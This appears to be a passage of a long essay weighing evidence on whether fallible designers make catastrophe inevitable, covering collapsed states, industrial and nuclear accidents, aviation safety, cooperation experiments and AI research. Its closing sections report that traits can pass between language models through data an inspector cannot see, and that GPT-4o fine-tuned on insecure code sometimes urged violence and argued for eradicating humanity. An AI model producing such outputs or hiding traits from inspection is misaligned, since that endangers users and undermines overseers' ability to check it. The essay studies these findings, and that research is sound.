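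A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much past 100. Because the risk for states stops rising, a few have lasted for millennia. The team found a similar pattern in Europe, China and the early civilisations of the Americas, although Washington State University quotes them as saying that Chinese dynasties lasted at most about 300 years.

This is the strongest statistical support for the pessimists. States seem to become less able to survive shocks as they age. Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, says that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on what is happening inside the society. But the team has not established what weakens older states. It could be a flaw in how people designed the state, exhausted soil, growing inequality, or rivals who have learned how to beat it.

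Part of the rise could also come from missing records. A kingdom that fell after twenty years left fewer inscriptions and coins than one that lasted three hundred. Suppose 1,000 states all face a constant 1% risk of ending each year. About 395 will end in their first fifty years, and about 239 of the remaining 605 will end in the next fifty, which is 39.5% in each period. If historians have lost all trace of half the states that ended in the first fifty years, only about 25% of the recorded states end in that period, but 39.5% of those left end in the next. The risk then seems to rise with age even though it is constant. Missing records couldn't easily explain an increase that continues for two centuries, unless states that lasted 100 years are also much harder to find than those that lasted 200.

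Scheffer doesn't expect modern societies to be immune to whatever destabilised the old ones. According to the University of Exeter's account of the study, the researchers also find "a glimmer of hope" in past societies that survived crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. A country that replaces its constitution every few decades might be doing something similar. These two datasets can't show whether it is, since one covers premodern states and the other starts in 1789.

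### What happens to people when a state ends

States end through conquests and coups as well as droughts and earthquakes, and their subjects can fare very differently. Odoacer deposed the last western Roman emperor in 476 and gave him a pension, but the Romans killed or enslaved nearly everyone in Carthage when they took the city in 146 BC. England and Scotland stopped being separate kingdoms in 1707 because their parliaments voted for a union. The Ming dynasty fell in the 1640s amid rebellion, famine and epidemics that killed millions.

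The collapse of a state may have been a relief to some of its people. James C. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states brought their subjects taxes, forced labour and crowd diseases. When such a state collapsed, many of its subjects may have walked away and lived better. Archaeologists notice an abandoned palace more readily than an improvement in farmers' health. Scott's argument applies best to the earliest states and would be hard to make about a modern city, whose inhabitants depend on distant farms and power stations.

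The date of a state's collapse doesn't show whether its ruler was pensioned off, as Odoacer did with Romulus Augustulus, or its capital was destroyed, as happened to Carthage. Even a proof that every state must end would therefore fall well short of the pessimists' conclusion.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Accident researchers are better placed than historians to explain how a small flaw grows into a large failure, because engineers can often reconstruct an industrial accident minute by minute, while historians argue about why any particular state fell.

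On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed. They also wrongly concluded from another instrument that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

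Each of these faults was ordinary. In *Normal accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used the case to argue that certain technologies will produce such accidents whoever runs them. He attributed the accidents to two properties of the system rather than to the errors of its owners, designers and operators.

He calls the first property interactive complexity, which means that parts of a system affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows quickly and automatically from the one before, with little slack and few chances to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to sort out a mix-up over enrolments. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers know what to watch for. A nuclear plant has both properties, so its operators don't have the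 time they need to work out what is happening.

Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. At Three Mile Island, the stuck valve was itself a safety device. Perrow also thought that no organisation could properly manage a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled obedience. According to a US health-research agency's summary of *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), he held that a major accident in such a system becomes more likely over time, whatever people do to increase safety.

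Gall made similar claims about systems in general, but supported them with jokes rather than evidence. Perrow is more useful because he identifies which systems to worry about. He also explains that tight coupling is one of the conditions that turn a flaw into a catastrophe, because nobody can correct the flaw in time. A government could become more tightly coupled if it let automated systems act on each other's decisions faster than officials could review them. Most governments today are very loosely coupled. A bad tax law, for example, takes months to pass and years to do its damage, which leaves time to correct it.

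Perrow called these accidents "normal" and "inevitable" because he thought they belonged to the nature of the system, but he also thought they were rare. He didn't claim that each one would be a catastrophe. The Three Mile Island accident destroyed an expensive reactor, but little radiation escaped, and investigators could not identify anyone it had killed. The plant's concrete containment building limited the harm after other safeguards had failed.

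### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did not have the frequent disasters Perrow's reasoning implied. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and came to call them high-reliability organisations.

In one story from this research, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched the deck. The next day they held a ceremony in the seaman's honour. Most organisations would have punished him, and the next man to lose a tool would not have reported it.

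The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that such organisations are supposed to share. They have several independent channels for communicating and deciding. The people nearest a danger have the authority to respond to it. Recruits join a strong culture of safety, crews train constantly, and everybody studies near misses and imagines new ways things could go wrong. This directly counters the inheritance premise, because the crews are as careless and forgetful as other people, yet the organisation still catches most of their mistakes.

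The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, though, so their sample has the same defect as a collection of disasters: it was selected by outcome. Carriers also enjoy conditions that few governments share. Crews launch and land aircraft thousands of times a year, everyone agrees what a crash is, and the navy will pay a great deal to avoid one. People who run a planned economy or a constitution get much slower and more ambiguous feedback.

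### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the command and control of American nuclear weapons because it was a hard case for Perrow and a favourable one for the optimists. The armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had never been an accidental nuclear war. Sagan searched military archives to find out whether this record came from reliable organisation or from luck.

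He found a long series of close calls, many of them during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. One night a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm was miswired, so pilots heard the signal to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

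A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Officers waited for the explosion, but none came. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

Sagan's most troubling case was a precaution that created a new way to start a war by mistake. The air force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its radar station at Thule, Greenland, so its crew could check whether the station was still standing if contact was lost. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in them went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, or if the aircraft had hit the station, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with the station and the bomber at once, which is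 what they expected to see at the start of a Soviet attack.

Sagan also found that the armed forces learned less from these incidents than the optimists expected, because officers often had reasons to hide them or play them down. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. Perrow wrote that Sagan had brought the theory "much closer to maturity".

The same record can support the other side, since every one of these incidents ended without a war. People noticed the bear, waited for the missile and stopped the aircraft. Whether that was reliability or luck depends on how many more such incidents the system could have absorbed, which nobody can tell from a record without catastrophes. If the risk of accidental nuclear war had been 3.8% in each of the roughly 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, people would still have had a 5% chance of avoiding one throughout. The absence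 of a war therefore rules out a yearly risk of 20% but barely counts against one of 2%, which would leave only a 13% chance of surviving another century. Survivorship also biases the record, since nobody would be alive to count a war that had killed everyone.

### How flying became safer

Airliners have made enough flights that their safety can be judged from actual accidents rather than near misses. Boeing counts 998 million commercial jet departures since 1959. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, using Boeing's data, reports more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the rate at 0.39 in 2005 and 0.09 in 2025.

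Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures the risk of death per passenger boarding. *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024) puts it at one in 350,000 for 1968–1977. MIT News' *Study* gives one in 750,000, one in 1.3 million and one in 2.7 million for the next three decades. The risk then fell to one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. It has roughly halved every decade, a trend Barnett calls "an aerial version of Moore's Law" in *Study*.

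The fatal accident rate for 2025 depends on which flights and accidents are counted. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the rate for scheduled flights compiled by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, fell from 0.27 fatal accidents per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes propeller aircraft and counts eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 0.21 per million. Airbus's rate of 0.09 is based on three accidents to jets. It leaves out the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Including it would raise the rate to 0.11. Annual counts this small vary widely. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists one fatal accident in 2023 and seven in 2024. Five-year averages show a clearer trend,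 from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

An accident in 1974 illustrates how the industry learns. A TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early, partly because the crew and the controllers understood a clearance differently, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling TWA's. American regulators then required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and the government set up a confidential scheme for crews of any airline to report near misses without fear of punishment.

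Early versions of the warning devices sensed only the ground directly below, so they reacted late to a steep slope ahead. Later ones compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. Airbus reports that crews flew working aircraft into the ground 87% less often per flight in the third generation of jets, which had such devices and better navigation displays, than in the second. The fourth generation has computers that stop a pilot from putting the aircraft into a dangerous attitude, and it has 91% fewer accidents from loss of control than the third. For all causes, Airbus gives fatal accident rates of 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 per million flights for the first to fourth generations.

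Airbus made most of the fourth-generation jets in service, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the aircraft from other improvements made while they were in use, including better airports, weather forecasts and training that teaches junior pilots to challenge a captain. But the evidence for specific safety features is persuasive, because engineers designed them to prevent common kinds of crashes, and those kinds then became much rarer.

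Accidents have also become less deadly. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 1,913 accidents before 2016, of which 614 (32%) killed somebody, and 306 in the ten years since, of which 31 (10%) did. Fatal accidents roughly halved between the last two decades even though airlines flew 22% more. If they kept halving every decade, all future decades together would have about as many fatal accidents as the last one did. Nothing guarantees that they will, but the decline so far is an example of a falling hazard in an industry whose aircraft Perrow himself classed as both complex and tightly coupled.

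People do not automatically learn from failures. IATA found that only 63% of the reports due on aviation accidents between 2019 and 2023 met the investigating countries' obligations under the international aviation treaty, and in Africa the figure was 19%. Redesign can also introduce new flaws. Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Regulators did not ground the aircraft after the first crash, in October 2018. A second crash followed less than five months later, and the two killed 346 people.

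Even a falling accident rate is a poor guide to how bad the worst accident could be. Fatal accidents became rarer in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 by ICAO's count, and the Air India crash caused two thirds of that year's deaths. ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026) describes the remaining problem as one of preventing "extremely rare but catastrophic events". The harm from an aircraft accident is at least limited. The deadliest in aviation history, a collision between two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people.

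### The four records together

| Record | What counts as failure | How often it occurs | How often it is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| National constitutions since 1789 | The country replaces or suspends the document | Half fail within about 19 years | Lifespans don't separate peaceful from violent endings |
| 324 premodern states | The state ceases to exist | The risk rises for about 200 years, then levels off | End dates don't show how the population fared |
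| Commercial jets | An accident with serious injury or major damage | 36 in 33.1 million departures in 2025 | 31 of 306 accidents in 2016–2025 killed anyone, and none killed on a mass scale |
| American nuclear weapons | A false alarm, or a serious accident with a weapon | 3,703 low-level false alerts in 18 months of 1979–1980; 32 serious accidents in 1950–1980 | No accidental nuclear explosion or war |

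Failure is common in all four records except aviation, so the pessimists are right to expect it. The last column offers much less support for their view. Catastrophes are either absent or limited in size for the two technologies. For constitutions and states, which are closer to the argument's subject, the figures most people quote don't measure catastrophe.

The nine hundred constitutions also provide fewer than nine hundred independent tests, because countries copy one another's constitutions and replace them in waves. When communist rule collapsed in Europe, for example, a group of countries replaced theirs within a few years for much the same reason. The sample of ancient states overrepresents those that lasted, by an unknown amount.

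No government has ever ruled the whole world, so there is no record of how often a world government fails. In the records that do exist, outsiders repeatedly helped correct failures. Allied armies defeated the Nazi government before West Germans wrote the Basic Law, and foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX while the American authorities were still defending it. Airlines also reached their present level of safety through 645 fatal jet accidents, and the industry survived each one and could study the wreckage. A world government would have no outsiders to correct it, and its first serious failure might leave no chance to try again.

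## Experiments in which people choose their own rules

Experimenters can give many small groups the same problem, let them choose their own rules and compare the results, which historians can't do with countries. The problem is usually a social dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone would be better off if nobody did. Alexander's fishermen face one when they decide whether to pay for a filter.

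### Promises and fines

Political theorists since Thomas Hobbes have often assumed that people won't keep a promise they're tempted to break unless an outside authority makes them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with groups of eight students who shared a resource. In each round, every student divided some tokens between a safe investment and the shared resource, which paid less per token the more the group put in. When each student had 25 tokens a round and couldn't talk to the others, the groups overused the resource and earned only about 21% of what they could have made from it.

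In some groups, students could fine each other but still not talk. A student could pay a fee to impose a larger fine on somebody else, and students did so eagerly, sometimes out of revenge. Their earnings from the resource rose to about 37% of the maximum, but fees and fines brought them down to about 9%. Other groups could talk once and then decide whether to have fines. Those that adopted fines earned about 90% of the maximum after fees and fines, compared with about 56% for those that rejected them. Members broke the agreed plan about 4% of the time in groups with fines and 42% of the time in groups without.

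The students who did so well with fines were no wiser than the ones who wasted their money on revenge. But there were only a handful of groups, and each chose for itself whether to adopt fines. The groups that did may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the choice of rule may not fully explain their success. Evidence from outside the laboratory helps a little. The conference version of *Covenants With and Without a Sword* reports that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organised themselves, watched each other and punished those who broke their agreements.

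### Moving to the group that punishes

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose at the start of every round whether to join a community with punishment or one without. The 84 participants played in seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. After choosing a community, each player received 20 tokens and could keep them or contribute them to a common project. The experimenters multiplied each community's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all 12 players were in the same community, each token contributed returned only about 0.13 of a token to its contributor, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

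Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In the community with punishment, players could see what the others had contributed and spend these tokens to punish or reward them. Each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one. A player would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, but 40 if nobody contributed.

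At first only 37% of players chose the community with punishment, and first-round earnings favored the other community. Free riders, who contributed 5 tokens or fewer, earned about 50 tokens without punishment and about 30 with it. More people tried free riding in the second round. But as contributions in the community without punishment fell, free riders there had less and less to take. From the fifth round on, people who contributed heavily in the community with punishment earned more than free riders in the other one. By the last round, 93% of players had chosen the community with punishment, and they contributed about 19 of their 20 tokens.

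This started with about 13% of all players, who in the first round both contributed generously and paid to punish people who didn't. Later arrivals mostly copied them. About 63% of the people who moved into the community with punishment began punishing at once, although they could have saved money by leaving it to others. More than a quarter of those who moved went straight from contributing nothing to contributing everything. The same flawed people behaved very differently under a different rule, much as Madison hoped officeholders would.

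In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven European cities with 1,008 participants, using the original software and instructions. They set the criteria for success in advance. In the last round, at least 75% of all players had to choose punishment, as did a majority of players in significantly more than half of the groups. Contributions and earnings also both had to be significantly higher with punishment than without it. Five of the seven laboratories met every criterion.

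| Laboratory | Chose punishment, first round | Chose punishment, last round | Last-round earnings with punishment | Last-round earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 37% | 93% | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
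| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 |

The initial dislike of punishment did not recur, so the original finding that experience converted a reluctant majority may be peculiar to those 84 people. The later pattern held up much better. In every city, people who chose punishment earned less at first but more by the end, although the difference in Oxford was small enough to be chance. In Valencia, punishment took about ten rounds to become profitable, and players contributed only about 11 tokens each even in the last round.

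Lo Iacono and colleagues warn, with good reason, against extending the result to places with other cultural traditions. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in sixteen cities, but players could not choose their community. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, many players punished people who had contributed more than they had, and the power to punish increased cooperation much less. The price of punishment was also arbitrary, and we can't tell from these experiments how expensive it could become before people stopped paying for it.

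### Voting for the worse rule

The players in those experiments could try a rule and see how people behaved under it before settling on it, but voters usually have to judge a new law before anyone has lived under it. In *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) found that most participants voted against a rule that would have made them better off, because they underestimated how much it would change other people's behaviour.

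A hypothetical example shows the mistake. Two players start with 5 points each. A player who cooperates gives up 2 points, and the other player gains 6. Without a tax, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 points when they could have had 9 by both cooperating. A reform then taxes cooperation by 1 point and defection by 4.

| Rule | Your choice | Your points if the other cooperates | Your points if the other defects |
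|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | Cooperate | 9 | 3 |
| No tax | Defect | 11 | 5 |
| Tax | Cooperate | 8 | 2 |
| Tax | Defect | 7 | 1 |

The tax lowers every number in the table. But it also makes cooperation the better choice for both players, so they should end up with 8 points each instead of 5. Someone who thinks the other player will behave the same way under either rule expects the tax to leave her 3 points worse off, even if she would adjust her own choice. In this example, a player should vote for the tax only if she expects it to raise the other player's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points.

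People also made the opposite mistake. They supported changes, such as abolishing the tax in the table, that gave everyone an immediate benefit but created a social dilemma. Dal Bó and colleagues also showed that mistaken beliefs caused the bad votes.

This counts against the expectation that voting will filter out designers' errors. In a later experiment of the same kind, 72.5% of participants preferred the worse rule. Condorcet's theorem implies that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is even more likely to be wrong. A majority of three such voters would choose the better rule only about 19% of the time.

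In the later experiment, reported in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) looked for ways to reduce the error. The 1,104 participants played five rounds without a reform. Most then voted on whether to adopt one, played five rounds under the winning rule, and voted again before a final round. In comparison groups, the experimenters assigned the rule. The instructions never used words such as "tax" or "punishment", so participants weren't simply reacting to an unpopular label.

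Experience reduced support for keeping the old rule in the second vote when the alternative was a tax. But a group that rejects a reform doesn't experience it, so the people who most need that experience may be the last to get it.

The other remedy was to change the reform. Under what Ghidoni and colleagues call a priority policy, a player who cooperates while the other defects receives a prize, which is taken from the defector's points. Suppose the prize is 3 points and there is no tax. A lone cooperator then gets 6 points and a lone defector 8, while two cooperators get 9 each and two defectors 5. Cooperation is again the better choice whatever the other player does. A pessimist who expects the other player to keep defecting can also see that she'd gain from the reform, since cooperating would get her 6 points, compared with 5 under the old rule. If both players cooperate, neither has to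 give up any points. Some countries similarly move registered organ donors up the waiting list if they need an organ themselves.

Support for the old rule fell from 72.5% to 58.3% when the experimenters added a prize and penalty to the tax, and to 30% when they dropped the tax and made the prize and penalty larger. The smaller drop is the cleaner test of the idea, because removing the tax also makes the reform more profitable for people with accurate beliefs. Many supporters of the old rule were also too optimistic about how much people would cooperate under it, and a tax that reduced everyone's earnings gave them little reason to switch.

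The economists in this case understood something that most participants did not, and they used it to write a rule that worked without anyone becoming wiser. That is a strong reply to the claim that human error must ruin whatever people design. But a designer could use the same insight to win votes for a harmful rule by making it attractive to people who don't think about how others will respond.

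### A rule designed by an AI from people's votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had an AI design a rule for a game. Over ten rounds, four players contributed coins to a fund, which grew by 60% and was shared according to a rule. One player received 10 coins each round, and the other three received equal amounts, which could be as low as 2 coins each.

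Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 4 each and contribute everything. The 17 coins grow to 27.2. Equal shares would give everyone 6.8. A second rule, which the researchers call libertarian, returns 1.6 coins for every coin contributed. It would give the rich player 8 and each of the others 6.4. A third rule, which they call liberal egalitarian, divides the coins according to the *fraction* of their own coins that people contributed. It would give the rich player about 3.9 and each of the others about 7.8.

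Under the third rule, which may look fairest, the rich player ends the round with 8.9 coins, including the 5 she kept. She would have ended with 10 if she had contributed nothing. In the experiments, the rich player's contributions stayed low under this rule, which left less for everyone to share. A rule that people will vote for therefore has to help the poorer players without discouraging the richest one from contributing.

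The researchers first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to play and vote as those people did. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to get a higher score, to find the sharing rule that won the most votes from the imitation players. They tested the rule on real people, added the new data and repeated the process. The final rule mostly paid people according to the fraction they contributed, as liberal egalitarianism does. But it also punished free riders, as Gürerk's players did, by giving almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

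New participants played under two rules and voted for the one they wanted to play under again for money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule, though it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule when wealth was most unequal. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to share out the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63.3% preferred the AI's rule to these human referees, who tended to reward poorer players too little for giving most of what they had.

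The referees had much less practice than the AI, though unlike the AI, they could remember what players had done in earlier rounds. A better comparison might be with a team of people who had months to write a rule and test it on the same imitation players. Still, none of the researchers had to know the winning rule in advance, so the experiment is a small counterexample to the claim that a design can't surpass its designers.

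The AI needed evidence of how people actually behave, because a mistaken assumption about them led to a worse rule. When the researchers trained another version on imaginary players who cared only about their own earnings, it favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the rich one soon stopped contributing. This left all four players worse off, and 57.2% of participants preferred the version trained on human data.

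Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that wins votes can also exploit a minority, and they say their results don't support letting an AI govern. In a 2025 follow-up by Koster and several of the same researchers, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, an AI trained to raise players' total earnings sustained a shared resource, partly by temporarily giving less to defectors. The researchers studied what it did and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand, which players liked better. Players seem to value being able to understand a rule, and people can't easily correct one they don't understand.

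### Groups of AI agents

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) replaced the human players with language models and gave five AI agents a lake to fish. The stock recovered each month if the agents left enough fish, and they could discuss limits after each catch. Most of the models soon emptied the lake, and even the best kept the fish alive in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody fished as they did.

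In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models a version of Gürerk's choice between communities with and without punishment. Some models built up steady cooperation. Others, including OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, contributed little. At least in those models, better reasoning evidently didn't make an agent better at living under shared rules.

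AI agents in *Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, came closer to revising a constitution. They lived in the video game Minecraft under laws that included a tax, and they could vote to amend those laws. They mostly obeyed the tax law. A few agents, told by the researchers to oppose taxes, campaigned against it, and the group then changed it. The researchers wrote the first constitution and designed the process for amending it. The experiment shows that such agents can change a rule, but it doesn't show whether they can tell good changes from bad ones.

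All these models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. Groups of AI agents also risk common-cause failure, because copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same flaw in a rule. Their training data includes a great deal of writing about social dilemmas, so an agent that cooperates in a familiar game may be repeating a textbook answer.

### What a short game leaves out

Nobody could lose much in any of these experiments. Koster and colleagues paid participants up to £8 for a game of 20 to 30 minutes. Players in the European replication each began with 1,000 tokens so that they would be unlikely to go bankrupt. Limiting losses is sensible in a laboratory, but it rules out the kind of mistake that the argument for doom is about, one that people can't recover from. A player who spent the first five rounds in the wrong community had 25 more to recover.

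The games also gave people very fast feedback. In the original experiment with two communities, those who chose punishment earned about 37 tokens a round before the fifth round, compared with about 43 for the others. They had to wait only a few minutes before they benefited from their choice. If each round had been a four-year term of government, they would have waited close to twenty years, and a rival party could have campaigned in several elections on how much poorer punishment had made everybody.

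Freedom to leave mattered just as much. The community without punishment shrank because its members could leave at the start of any round, and they could see the average earnings in both communities before deciding. As Bostrom warned, people living under a singleton could neither leave nor make such a comparison. The experiment by Ghidoni and colleagues came closer to that situation because participants had only one rule at a time, and most initially voted to keep the bad one.

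The experimenters also enforced the rules for choosing rules. No player could cancel the next vote, hide the results or stop other players from moving. Chinese officials who knew in 1959 that the grain quotas were starving people had no such protection.

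## Evidence from AI systems built by fallible people

AI researchers can train one copy of a language model on faulty examples and another on sound ones, then ask both the same questions. Historians can't run a similar experiment, because they can't repeat the 1930s with one more error in the Weimar constitution. AI researchers can also measure whether a system outperforms the people or programs that taught it, which directly tests the premise that systems inherit their makers' flaws.

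### Copied faults

Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rost (2026) recounts in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that an investigation found substantial racial disparities in its predictions. Researchers later found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information about each case. Biased records can cause such disparities. If the police arrest some groups more readily than others, a program fitted to arrest records will rate those groups as riskier, even if its programmers have no such prejudice.

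Language models can exaggerate a human bias as well as copy it. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that language models showed this bias more strongly than a sample of Americans did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a moral question could reverse their advice. But the models were more altruistic than the Americans when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

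In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pick up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers. Then they trained a second copy of the same original model a little further on the remaining lists. The second copy was never told that it loved owls, yet it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

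An inspector who read the student's training data would have seen only numbers, so a fault passed on this way would be very hard to catch. Researchers disagree about how reliably this happens. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models. The method also failed when the bias was a whole opinion, such as the belief that AI is superior to humans.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, call the effect fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. In one experiment, the teacher model's favourite animal was the wolf. The student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when given the same background instructions as in training, but in only about 13% when given none. The rate before training was about 9%. The effect disappeared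 when they retrained the whole model instead of an add-on.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, accept that retraining the whole student model usually prevents a teacher model's preference from transferring to it, but they still think the effect matters. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that had been told to love cats. A student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a completely retrained student. Complete retraining could also pass on the preference, but only with far more data. Developers often use small add-ons, partly because these change a model less. In these experiments, methods meant to limit side effects made the transfer stronger.

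The experiments show that a company training new models on the output of older ones could copy a fault its staff can't see in the data. They don't show that every flaw will spread to every system, because a preference for cats is harmless and traits pass most easily between copies of the same original model.

### Students that surpass their teachers

An AI model can inherit faults from the model that teaches it and still outperform it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisors. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers.

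*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzling result with a student that is right 60% of the time, learns from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, and ends up at 75%. If the same student would have reached 80% with correct answers, it has made half of the possible improvement over its teacher, or (75 − 70) ÷ (80 − 70). Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the possible improvement when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tests, and nearly 80% when they also encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions.

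This is possible because the larger model has already learned a great deal before it receives any labels. The labels mainly show which of its abilities the task requires. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved in simplified models that a student can surpass its teacher in several ways. For example, if the teacher fit its own data too closely, the student can smooth out the resulting errors. The student can also learn the easy part of a task from the teacher and supply the hard part from its earlier training.

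The findings are less reassuring about whether people could supervise a superhuman AI. GPT-2-level labels worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the study's closest task to teaching an AI what people want. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the teacher became weaker relative to the student.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may have been too easy. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of human writing, with examples of people performing such tasks well, but there are no examples of superhuman work to train a superhuman system on. Future systems will also probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they might learn to reproduce their supervisors' mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may have had little ability to imitate the mistakes of a small model.

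Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model to predict the next move in records of human chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the records. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, in which the model nearly always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability instead of varying its moves as the players did.

If half of the players in a given position find the best move and the rest divide equally among ten different blunders, a model that copies the players faithfully will blunder half the time, but a model that always chooses the most common move will never blunder there. Choosing the most common move works like a majority vote in Condorcet's theorem, so it fails when most players make the same mistake. It also doesn't help in the same way with political questions that have no correct answer.

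### From insecure code to threats against humanity

Premise 3 of the argument for doom requires a flaw to do far more harm than its designers would expect. Something like this seemed to happen in an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security weakness. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money or arguing for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

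*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so weaknesses in the code alone were not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the model also learned from what the examples implied about the motives of someone who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

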